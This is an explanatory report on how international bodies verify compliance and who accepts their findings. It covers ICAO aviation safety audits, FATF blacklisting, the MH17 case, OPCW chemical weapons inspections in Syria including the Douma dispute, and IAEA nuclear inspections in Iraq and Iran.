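ICAO offers two pieces of evidence, and neither settles whether its audits made flying safer. One is a chart of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024. ICAO projected accidents by applying the lowest pre-audit accident rate to each later year's traffic, and far fewer happened than projected. But the chart has no comparison group. Aircraft, cockpit warning systems and pilot training all improved over the same decades, and accident rates had been falling long before the audits began in 1999. ICAO also names better technology and other oversight measures as contributing causes.

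The other evidence comes from repeat audits. When ICAO audited a country again, the score rose in 50 cases, by 20.8 points on average, and fell in 39, by 15.3, for an average net gain of 4.9 points. ICAO treats this as a sign that audits strengthen oversight. The gain is encouraging, but some of it could have come without any audit, because ICAO chooses whom to audit partly on the basis of earlier results and countries with poor scores have the most room to rise. The 39 declines also show that a regulator can get worse after it passes, as inspectors leave and rules go out of date.

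Both measures are only indirect indicators of passenger safety. Fatal accidents are now so rare that a few crashes dominate a year's record. Large airliners in scheduled service had ten fatal accidents in 2024 and four in 2025, yet deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash in 2025 killed 260 people. With only four accidents in 38 million flights, a year's figures can't show which regulators did their job. A better study would compare countries that ICAO audited or the FAA downgraded with similar countries that were neither audited nor downgraded, over many years, and would include less serious incidents.

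Accident investigation, the area with the lowest audit score (56% in 2024), is also weak in practice. IATA, the airlines' trade association, found that investigators finished on time only 63% of reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023, and 19% in Africa, according to UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*. Without those reports, other countries learn less from a crash.

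### When banks do the punishing

Third parties other than governments can enforce standards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. About 200 jurisdictions have adopted its recommendations, though no treaty backs it. Since 2010 it has kept a "black" list and a "grey" list of countries that fall short, and it announces changes three times a year.

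The lists carry no official penalty for most of the countries on them, but banks penalize those countries in practice. The political scientist Julia Morse describes in Microsoft's collection how banks elsewhere typically charge clients from listed countries more and take longer to process their payments. Banks have their own reasons for doing this. They can be fined heavily at home for handling dirty money, and the lists help them see, with little effort, where to look more closely.

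In a 2019 article and her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), Morse tested whether listing changes what governments do. She found that listed countries made the financing of terrorism a crime, in the form the FATF recommends, sooner than other countries did. This is better evidence than ICAO has for its audits, because unlisted countries serve as a comparison. But the FATF chooses countries for their poor records, so listed countries may differ from the rest in other ways that affect how fast they legislate. A parliament can also pass a law in weeks that the police never apply, much as ICAO's members have improved their rulebooks faster than their enforcement.

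In both fields, outsiders act in their own interest on information that somebody else has paid for. The FATF's method is more automatic, because thousands of banks make their own decisions and no minister has to take responsibility for offending a friendly government. It is also cruder, because a bank that finds a whole country too much trouble may drop honest clients along with the criminals.

### War

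The arrangement fails when a government's armed forces cause the danger. Each country decides whether to close its own airspace, and ICAO can only advise. In July 2014, Ukraine had closed the airspace over its eastern war zone up to 32,000 feet. Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was crossing at 33,000 feet when a missile destroyed it, killing all 298 people on board. A Dutch-led investigation concluded in 2016 that the missile system came from Russia and fired from separatist-held territory. Russia denies any involvement.

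In 2022 the Netherlands and Australia took Russia to the ICAO Council, which can settle disputes about the Chicago Convention. They couldn't go directly to the International Court of Justice because Russia doesn't accept its jurisdiction (Stars and Stripes, 2025). In May 2025 the Council ruled that Russia had breached Article 3 *bis*, which requires governments to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The written decision followed on 30 June. This was the Council's first ruling on the merits of any dispute, according to *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026). The Netherlands and Australia also wanted an order that Russia negotiate over reparations (Government of the Netherlands, *ICAO Council*, 2025).

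Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025, as the Convention allows. Russia mainly argues that the Convention doesn't cover the shooting, and that the Council had no authority to judge it, because Article 89 leaves governments their "freedom of action" in case of war. The Council had answered that operations in keeping with the laws of war don't breach Article 3 *bis*, which implies that unlawful ones can. Pezzano adds that a government shouldn't gain an exemption by starting a war illegally, but concedes that this would be hard to apply to eastern Ukraine in 2014, because no authoritative body has found that Russia was the aggressor there then. Russia also disputes the evidence and the standard of proof, according to the American Society of International Law.

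Under the Convention, such an appeal suspends the Council's decision until the court has ruled. The Russian agency Prime (2026) reports that Russia was still pursuing the case in November 2026, saying it wanted to expose the investigators' bias. Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia's 'deplorable' MH17 appeal* quotes a Russian statement calling the Council's ruling a "pre-arranged decision". Russia has a strong motive to attack the ruling, but the Council consists of governments, not judges, so the accusation is easier to believe than it would be of a court.

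Outsiders have little left to threaten Russia with. Many Western governments closed their airspace to Russian airlines in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the ICAO Council that year, failed to regain it in 2025, and did not run in November 2026, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN (2026). To comply, Russia would have to accept responsibility for 298 deaths, which is far harder than hiring more inspectors.

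The question of who closes airspace arose again in September 2026, when Ukraine asked ICAO to help stop all civil flights over Russia because growing numbers of Ukrainian drones were operating there. Russia asked ICAO to condemn Ukraine's warnings to pilots as unlawful interference. According to the Azerbaijani outlet Vesti.az, ICAO spoke of a growing danger to civil aircraft in conflict zones but named no country. Airlines and their home regulators still had to decide for themselves whether to fly.

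Interference with satellite navigation raises the same difficulty. Jamming drowns out the signals that aircraft use to find their position, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. In its March 2026 safety report, IATA said that reported jamming had risen by 67% and spoofing by 193%. ICAO cannot remedy this by issuing a significant safety concern, because the interference usually comes from military transmitters that a government runs on purpose, often outside the country whose flights it disturbs. The Baltic states' complaints to the ITU have not stopped it either. Airports and airlines can, however, depend less on satellites. In 2024 Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia, where landing approaches relied on satellite signals, and resumed them a month later, once the airport had an approach that used ground stations.

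## How does the OPCW check for chemical weapons, and who accepts what it finds?

Governments generally want to pass an ICAO audit, but some governments that the OPCW inspects want it to find nothing, so the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspectors stronger powers. The convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and 193 countries have joined it. Few dispute the OPCW's findings on what a chemical is or whether a government has destroyed its declared stock, but they disagree when it names a government as having used a chemical weapon.

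### From declaration to laboratory

A government that joins has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons, the plants that made them and its plan for destroying both. Inspectors compare the stores with the declaration, count and seal the munitions, and take samples to confirm their contents. They stay at the destruction plant from the start of the work until the last munition is destroyed, watching in person and through cameras and instruments.

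The destruction of declared stocks ended in July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last munition at Blue Grass, Kentucky. By then, the OPCW (2023) had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The United States took 26 years to destroy its stocks instead of the planned ten, but inspectors could report throughout how much was left.

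Part of this record was easy by the test of Downs and colleagues, because Congress had in 1985 ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to stop production and make deep cuts. The convention's main contribution was to eliminate the rest and to let every other government check.

Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants, to make it harder for anyone to produce new weapons. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use, is in Schedule 1. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas, is in Schedule 2. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War that factories now use in bulk to make plastics, is in Schedule 3. Schedule 2 plants get at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, and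 Schedule 3 plants get at least 120 hours. Chlorine is in none of the schedules because waterworks and factories everywhere use it, but the convention still forbids its use as a weapon.

Inspectors seal each sample and start a chain of custody, a written record of everyone who handles it. The OPCW's own laboratory divides the sample, adds blanks and decoys spiked with known chemicals, and sends a set to at least two designated laboratories. These belong to member states, including the United States, Russia and China, and must keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests. Their chemists don't know which samples are genuine. The OPCW normally relies on a result only if two laboratories agree, so a government that rejects it has to explain how scientists in two countries made the same mistake.

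Under the convention, a member that suspects another of cheating may ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any place in that member's territory, declared or not. The accused government cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, and the council has twelve hours to vote. The accused government may cover up equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it must let the team inside the site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.

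No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW inspects a country that another member accuses of breaking the treaty. The accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, might have to reveal how its spies knew where to look, and could expect the accused country to request an inspection in return. After a former Russian spy was poisoned with a Russian-developed Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm what the chemical was. The OPCW did so, but Britain did not ask it to inspect Russia.

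### How many sites must inspectors visit?

The OPCW cannot visit every plant each year, so it has to choose a sample. Suppose that a government has declared 100 sites, that five of them are breaking the rules, and that inspectors pick *n* sites at random. Each violator escapes with a probability of 1 − *n*/100, so all five escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/100)⁵. More generally, with *N* sites and *d* violators, inspectors who accept a probability β of missing every violator must visit

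*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)).

For a 95% chance of catching at least one of the five violators, β is 0.05. The fifth root of 0.05 is about 0.55, so inspectors must visit about 45 sites. The table gives the exact chance for different numbers of visits.

| Sites visited, out of 100 declared | Five violators among them | One violator among them | Five violators, all at undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|---|
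| 10 | 42% | 10% | 0% |
| 20 | 68% | 20% | 0% |
| 45 | 95% | 45% | 0% |
| 95 | over 99.9% | 95% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If there is only one violator instead of five, inspectors need 95 visits for the same confidence. The calculation also assumes that inspectors always notice a violation when they visit a guilty site. If they notice only 80% of the time, they need about 56 visits to catch at least one of five violators. If they notice 40% of the time, even visiting all 100 sites gives them only a 92% chance.

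In the years before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected 241 plants a year out of roughly 5,000 open to inspection. If five of those plants were breaking the rules and inspectors chose plants at random, they would have about a 22% chance of finding at least one violator in a given year. The OPCW improves these odds by visiting riskier plants more often, and even a modest chance of being caught may deter a company that has a lot to lose.

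Extra visits to declared sites don't raise the chance of finding undeclared ones, because inspectors choose which sites to visit from the declared list. Less than six months before the Salisbury poisoning, the OPCW had verified the destruction of Russia's declared stock. That verification was accurate, but it covered only what Russia had declared. To find undeclared sites, inspectors need another source of information, such as a satellite picture, a defector, or a trace of a chemical that the government never listed.

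### What Syria declared and what it did

In August 2013 rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, then agreed with Russia on a plan for removing Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention on 14 September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships carried out of the country in 2014. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), other member states destroyed all the chemicals, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production plants. Bashar al-Assad's government gave up these chemicals and plants during a civil war because of a military threat from outside the agency.

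Inspectors soon found inconsistencies in Syria's declaration. From 2014 the OPCW raised 26 issues with Syria, and by May 2026 it had resolved only seven. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared or whose fate nobody had verified. For more than a decade the OPCW told member states in its monthly reports that it could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete.

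Chemical attacks continued, many of them with chlorine, which Syria could keep for ordinary purposes. In 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission, which could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. The UN Security Council set up a joint UN–OPCW investigation in 2015 to identify who was responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard gas. The investigation closed after Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal in late 2017.

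No member has a veto in the OPCW. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria, and the new Investigation and Identification Team started work a year later. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame. Supporters answered that the convention makes members collectively responsible for reviewing compliance. The team reports facts that it has "reasonable grounds" to believe, and leaves member states to decide whether a government has broken the convention.

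In April 2020 the team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and plants behind the attacks and any others it still had, and to resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office, the first time they had done this to any member, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Eighty-seven governments voted for the suspension, 15 voted against and 34 abstained, so fewer than half of the OPCW's members supported it. Assad's government never complied, which is unsurprising because losing a vote in The Hague hurt it far less than admitting to the attacks would have.

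### The dispute over Douma

In April 2018 the Syrian army was retaking Douma, a town near Damascus, from rebels. On the evening of 7 April dozens of people died in an apartment building with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof. A second cylinder had gone through the roof of an empty building nearby and lay on a bed. Syria and Russia said their opponents had staged the scene. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets, before the OPCW's fact-finding mission could examine either building.

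The mission's final report came in March 2019. Somebody had tampered with the site, but the inspectors concluded that the chemical was probably chlorine, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*. In May a website run by a group of academics published an internal "Engineering Assessment" that the mission had left out of its report. Its author, the OPCW inspector Ian Henderson, thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them, which would point to the rebels.

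WikiLeaks then published internal emails and drafts, which Consortium News' *New Leaks Shatter OPCW's Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* (2020) uses to argue that senior officials shut out inspectors who had been to Douma and distorted key evidence. According to a United Nations (2020) record, Henderson told an informal meeting of Security Council members in January 2020 that by July 2018 his colleagues had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had happened. He said that he was not a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard.

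The agency's first answer was more about the inspectors than their arguments. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes Henderson ("Inspector A") as someone who helped the mission but was never a member of it. It accuses him of giving secret files to university professors after his superior had told him not to contact anyone outside the agency. A second dissenter, "Inspector B", had never left the command post in Damascus. He had agreed in writing to the mission's interim report, and he left the OPCW in August 2018, before colleagues did most of the analysis. Both men refused to cooperate with the inquiry, which did not find enough evidence that either had sent the assessment to the website.

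These facts explain why Henderson might have lacked some of the evidence, but they don't show whether his calculations were wrong. The Investigation and Identification Team answered that question in its own study of Douma, published in January 2023 (OPCW, 2023). The team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that chlorine from the one on the roof had killed 43 people, whom it identified by name.

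| Argument for staging | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| A cylinder falling 500 metres or more would have gone right through the first roof, and this one did not | Henderson gave no reason for the 500-metre minimum; a drop from about 175 metres fits the damage |
| The hole in the second roof was 166 cm long, too short for the cylinder with its metal frame and fins (167.5 cm) | The impact bent the fins and shortened the whole to about 150 cm |
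| The second cylinder could not have ended up on the bed, which was not under the hole | It could have bounced off the floor and turned around |
| Someone could have spread bleach to imitate chlorine gas | The chemical traces were strongest under the cylinder and faded towards the street, as they would with a heavy gas |
| Someone could have brought in bodies from elsewhere | The bodies showed no wounds from blows or shrapnel, and their stiffness indicated death 9 to 16 hours or less before rescuers carried them out |

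The chemical evidence is the most convincing. Conifer wood forms a particular pair of compounds when exposed to chlorine gas, and the laboratories found the pair in both buildings. No chemist had published this reaction at the time of the attack, so a forger would have needed to know something that specialists did not. A forger would also have had to carry cylinders weighing almost 300 kilograms each up narrow stairs under heavy shelling. Observers recorded at least five helicopters of the right type over Douma during the half hour when witnesses said the attack happened.

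The account of how the second cylinder reached the bed is weaker, because the team's ballistics expert showed only that the cylinder could conceivably have bounced there. Syria also never let the team visit the site, so the team relied on the fact-finding mission's samples and measurements, photographs, witnesses and material that governments chose to supply.

Most Western governments and outside specialists accepted the OPCW's account. Even before the 2023 study, the investigative website Bellingcat and other independent experts had concluded that the leaks did not undermine that account, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*. Russia did not accept it. The team that did the 2023 study was part of the OPCW, so anyone who already believed that management had distorted the evidence had little reason to trust its next report. The OPCW could have weakened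 that suspicion by publishing Henderson's objections in 2019 along with its reasons for rejecting them. Instead, the public first saw the objections in a leak, and the OPCW took almost four more years to reply in detail.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW back. In March and April 2025, inspectors visited a dozen sites in and around Damascus, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). The OPCW now had information on more than 100 locations beyond the 26 that Assad's government had declared. By May 2026, its teams had visited over 20 places, interviewed former weapons scientists and taken samples from decaying buried barrels. Laboratories found two chemical warfare agents in the samples. The government also handed over boxes of documents,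 including 34 boxes in one day.

In May 2026, inspectors working with the Syrian authorities made the largest find, dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in the coastal north and the centre of the country. UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The Syrian state news agency's *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026) reports that the finds also included bombs of the type dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. Syria then added a production plant, two stores and a chemical used to make nerve agents to its declaration.

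These finds are unusually good evidence that the OPCW is reliable. Its inspectors had reported since 2014 that Syria's declaration was incomplete, which the government denied, and the inspectors turned out to be right. The munitions also support the OPCW's attribution of the sarin attacks to Assad's forces, but they don't settle the argument over Douma, where the weapon was chlorine in ordinary industrial cylinders.

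Some chemicals are weaker evidence of weapons than others because they have other uses. Explosives makers use hexamine, for example, an additive that Abdulghany considers a signature of the Assad regime's sarin. His commentary from a Syrian human rights group, *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, emphasises the recovery of hexamine. Inspectors had found it in 2018 in a Douma warehouse that Assad's government called a rebel chemical weapons factory, and had concluded that the people there were making explosives.

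In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights, as Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reported. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete all the measures demanded of Assad first, and as of May it had completed none. But in November 2025 the members had changed the rule so that the Council could reward progress. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found aerial bombs, all of them empty. These were the first chemical munitions whose destruction in Syria the OPCW had verified since 2014.

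Inspectors still have much work to do in Syria. In January 2026 Syria reported that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and its army opened an investigation. Fighting in the region forced OPCW staff out of the country from mid-March until April. Syria's ambassador to the UN said Israeli attacks had impeded some searches, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In early November a team found what it believes is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. That month the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that she and Syrian ministers had agreed to work faster, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

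Even this evidence did not persuade Russia. At the Security Council in June 2026, its delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said the agency had "long ago compromised itself". Russia had backed Assad throughout the war, and accepting the findings would mean admitting that it had vouched for a false declaration. Syria's new leaders, by contrast, gain from exposing their predecessor and want better relations with the West. The inspectors' legal powers were the same before and after December 2024. The Security Council had required Syria to give them immediate access to any site since 2013, but it took a change of government to make Syria comply.

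### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it created no agency to check compliance. Members exchange voluntary annual reports on their laboratories, though many don't send one. A government that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

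The Soviet Union had a veto and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies. It signed in 1972, then secretly expanded its biological weapons work into the largest such programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth, but no inspector had the right to visit the site, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

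Scientists who defected from 1989 onwards described the programme from the inside, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues then went to Sverdlovsk and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip directly downwind of the laboratory.

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that inspections would expose companies' secrets and defence work without catching cheats. The second objection is serious because biological weapons are easier to hide than chemical ones. A military chemical arsenal runs to many tonnes, and its traces can last for years in concrete or wood, but a government can grow germs from a tiny sample in the same tanks that make vaccines, then sterilise the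 tanks within hours. Inspectors like the OPCW's might well have visited a Soviet biological weapons institute and seen nothing illegal.

In Syria, OPCW inspectors failed for a decade to find the hidden weapons, but they could list 26 specific discrepancies in the country's declaration, and that list showed later teams where to look. Nobody could draw up such a list for the Soviet biological weapons programme because the Biological Weapons Convention didn't require declarations, so the Soviet Union had no discrepancies to explain. In 2022 Russia used the convention's complaints procedure to allege that the United States was running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. The Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation by three votes to two, with ten members abstaining. The convention had no standing body of inspectors to check the claim, so governments had to judge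 it largely by what they already thought of Russia and the United States.

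## Why have nuclear inspectors been overruled or shut out?

Nuclear inspectors do much the same work as the OPCW's, and governments have twice gone to war while inspections were under way. In early 2003 the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and the United States and Britain invaded anyway. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, before the UN Security Council had considered the finding. Inspectors can detect a breach, but governments decide how to respond, and they don't have to wait for the inspectors or agree with them.

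### How inspectors count uranium

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed countries. Its other members promise not to build nuclear weapons, and each signs a safeguards agreement under which it declares its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declaration. Much of the work is bookkeeping. For each plant, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

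If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 450 kg, it should end with 1,050 kg. If inspectors measure 1,046 kg, somebody may have taken 4 kg, but the scales may also be slightly off, or some uranium may be stuck in the pipes.

At a large plant, such errors can hide the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. If σ is the standard error of the calculation, inspectors who want to keep false alarms down to 5% can raise the alarm only when more than about 1.65σ appears to be missing. They then have a 95% chance of noticing a theft only if it is at least 3.3σ. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 1%, σ is 80 kg, so inspectors checking the annual accounts could reliably detect only a loss of about 260 kg or more. The IAEA counts 8 kg as enough for one bomb. More frequent measurements help, as do cameras and tamper-evident seals, which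 show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The agency calls the unbroken record they provide "continuity of knowledge". If inspectors lose it, they have to measure everything again.

These methods cover only declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at a site the IAEA had visited regularly. In 1997 the Board therefore approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which a government declares far more, including its manufacture of enrichment centrifuges. The protocol also lets inspectors visit undeclared places at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces there to check for traces of uranium.

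Better detection doesn't guarantee that violations will be stopped. In 1992, IAEA samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more times than it had admitted. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites, and the IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993. After nearly a decade of bargaining, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and then left the NPT. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

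### Who decides that a country has cheated

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board votes on whether the facts amount to "non-compliance", and if it finds that they do, it must report the country to the Security Council. The Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but each of its five permanent members has a veto.

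The Board doesn't treat every breach alike. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier, some of it to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. In September 2005 it found Iran, which had hidden its enrichment work for 18 years, non-compliant. The next February it reported Iran to the Security Council, which later imposed sanctions. The difference is defensible, since South Korea's experiments were tiny and it cooperated afterwards. But South Korea was also an American ally, and the vote doesn't show how much that mattered.

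### Two inspectorates for Iraq

After the 1991 war the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the rest. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and went on paying their salaries. Few people outside government know how to take apart a nerve gas bomb, so this arrangement gave UNSCOM skilled staff quickly.

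UNSCOM was good at its job. It supervised the destruction of nearly 40,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. It also noticed that Iraq had imported tonnes more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used. Under pressure over these imports, Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

Relying on borrowed staff also let intelligence agencies infiltrate UNSCOM. The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that for three years American agencies had, without UNSCOM's knowledge, planted agents and listening equipment in its teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and it turned out to be partly right. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

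The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, paid from 0.8% of the revenue from Iraqi oil sales. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA for 16 years, ran the commission. He accepted tips from intelligence services but refused to give them anything in return.

### What the inspectors reported before the invasion

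In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and inspectors returned on 27 November. By mid-March UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found a dozen empty chemical warheads in one depot and established that the Al Samoud 2 missile flew farther than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq began destroying these missiles on 1 March and had scrapped about 70 when the inspectors left.

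In January, Blix told the Council that Iraq readily gave inspectors access but did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. Iraqi records left about 6,500 chemical bombs and a large quantity of anthrax unexplained. Blix warned that this gap did not mean the weapons existed, just as a shortfall in a plant's uranium accounts doesn't prove theft.

The IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, could be more definite. On 7 March, after 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites, he reported no evidence or plausible sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. American officials had said that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but the inspectors concluded that the tubes were for ordinary rockets. American and British officials had also said that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, and in February the United States gave the IAEA copies of letters about a sale from Niger. The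 letters were forgeries. One, dated October 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989, which a web search could have revealed.

Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television on 16 March that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong". Blix had asked for some more months, but the United States, Britain and Spain stopped seeking the Council's authorisation on 17 March. The UN withdrew its inspectors the next day, and the invasion began on 20 March.

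The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of about 1,400 people, then searched the occupied country. In its autumn 2004 report, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, had ended its nuclear programme the same year, and had no biological weapons programme after the mid-1990s. It found only a few old chemical munitions. The group also concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. That is relevant to judging the war, but it doesn't count against the inspectors, who had reported on what Iraq possessed.

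### Who believed them

UNMOVIC's better design had some effect. It had no spying scandal, so governments that opposed the war could quote its reports freely. Mexico and Chile, then Security Council members that depended heavily on trade with the United States, never agreed to support an invasion, though their voters' opposition to the war was also a reason. Saddam Hussein still accused UNMOVIC's inspectors of intelligence work, but he let them in while a large American army was gathering on Iraq's borders.

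The American government's doubts were about something else. It feared that Iraq could fool honest inspectors, as it had fooled the IAEA before 1991. A short calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a government starts with a belief *p* that weapons exist, and thinks that inspectors would miss them with probability *m*. After inspectors report finding nothing, its belief should fall to

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

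| Chance that inspectors would miss hidden weapons | Belief after a clean report, starting at 90% | Belief after a clean report, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 28% |
| 50% | 82% | 18% |
| 10% | 47% | 4% |

If a government is 90% sure that a country is cheating and thinks little of the inspectors, it will barely change its mind when they find nothing. Even if it thinks they would catch nine in ten cheats, it will still see about even odds that the country is cheating, which may seem intolerable if it imagines a nuclear attack on one of its cities. Putting the inspectors on UN contracts reduces the fear that they work for someone else, but not the fear that they will miss something.

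There is evidence against this account's assumption that Washington was open to persuasion. British minutes of a meeting in July 2002, four months before the inspectors arrived, record the head of the intelligence service MI6 reporting after talks in Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Britain's official inquiry concluded in 2016 that the country joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options. If Washington had already decided to invade, a better inspectorate could not have changed that.

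### Why governments share secrets with inspectors

Governments with spies hold most of the tips that lead inspectors to hidden sites. In a 2019 article and their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that these governments fear exposing their sources, and will share more with an agency that can act on the information while keeping it confidential.

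Carnegie and Carson tested this on the IAEA, which strengthened its protection of intelligence in the 1990s. They combined data on intelligence disclosures to the agency with an analysis of every known case of nuclear proliferation. After the reforms, governments shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The timing leaves some doubt about the cause, because the reforms followed both the discovery of Iraq's secret programme and the end of the Cold War, and either could have made governments more willing to share. They also see a drawback, since the governments that supply intelligence gain influence over where inspectors look.

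Some tips are also bad. Blix said in June 2003 that UNMOVIC had found anything at all at only three of the sites that intelligence services had suggested, and never a weapon of mass destruction. An agency therefore needs its own evidence before it accuses anyone. In Iran, inspectors gathered such evidence by following up a tip. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, as a secret nuclear store in 2018. Inspectors sampled the site the next year and found particles of processed uranium, which Iran has never explained to their satisfaction.

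### Iran, from the Board's finding to a second war

By May 2025 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, had concluded that Turquzabad and two other undeclared places were linked to a nuclear programme that Iran had run until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by nineteen votes to three, with eleven abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against (Murphy, 2025, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*). The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), placed the matter within the Security Council's competence but deferred the decision on when to report it formally to the Council.

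Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States bombed three sites on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to be running.

On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* says that the law bans new cameras, inspectors' visits and reporting, and that Iran expelled the inspectors on 4 July. The IAEA's September 2025 report says instead that the agency had decided by the end of June to withdraw them for their safety. The law allows cooperation to resume only after Iran receives assurances about the security of its sites and scientists,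 but RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* points out that it is unclear who is supposed to give them.

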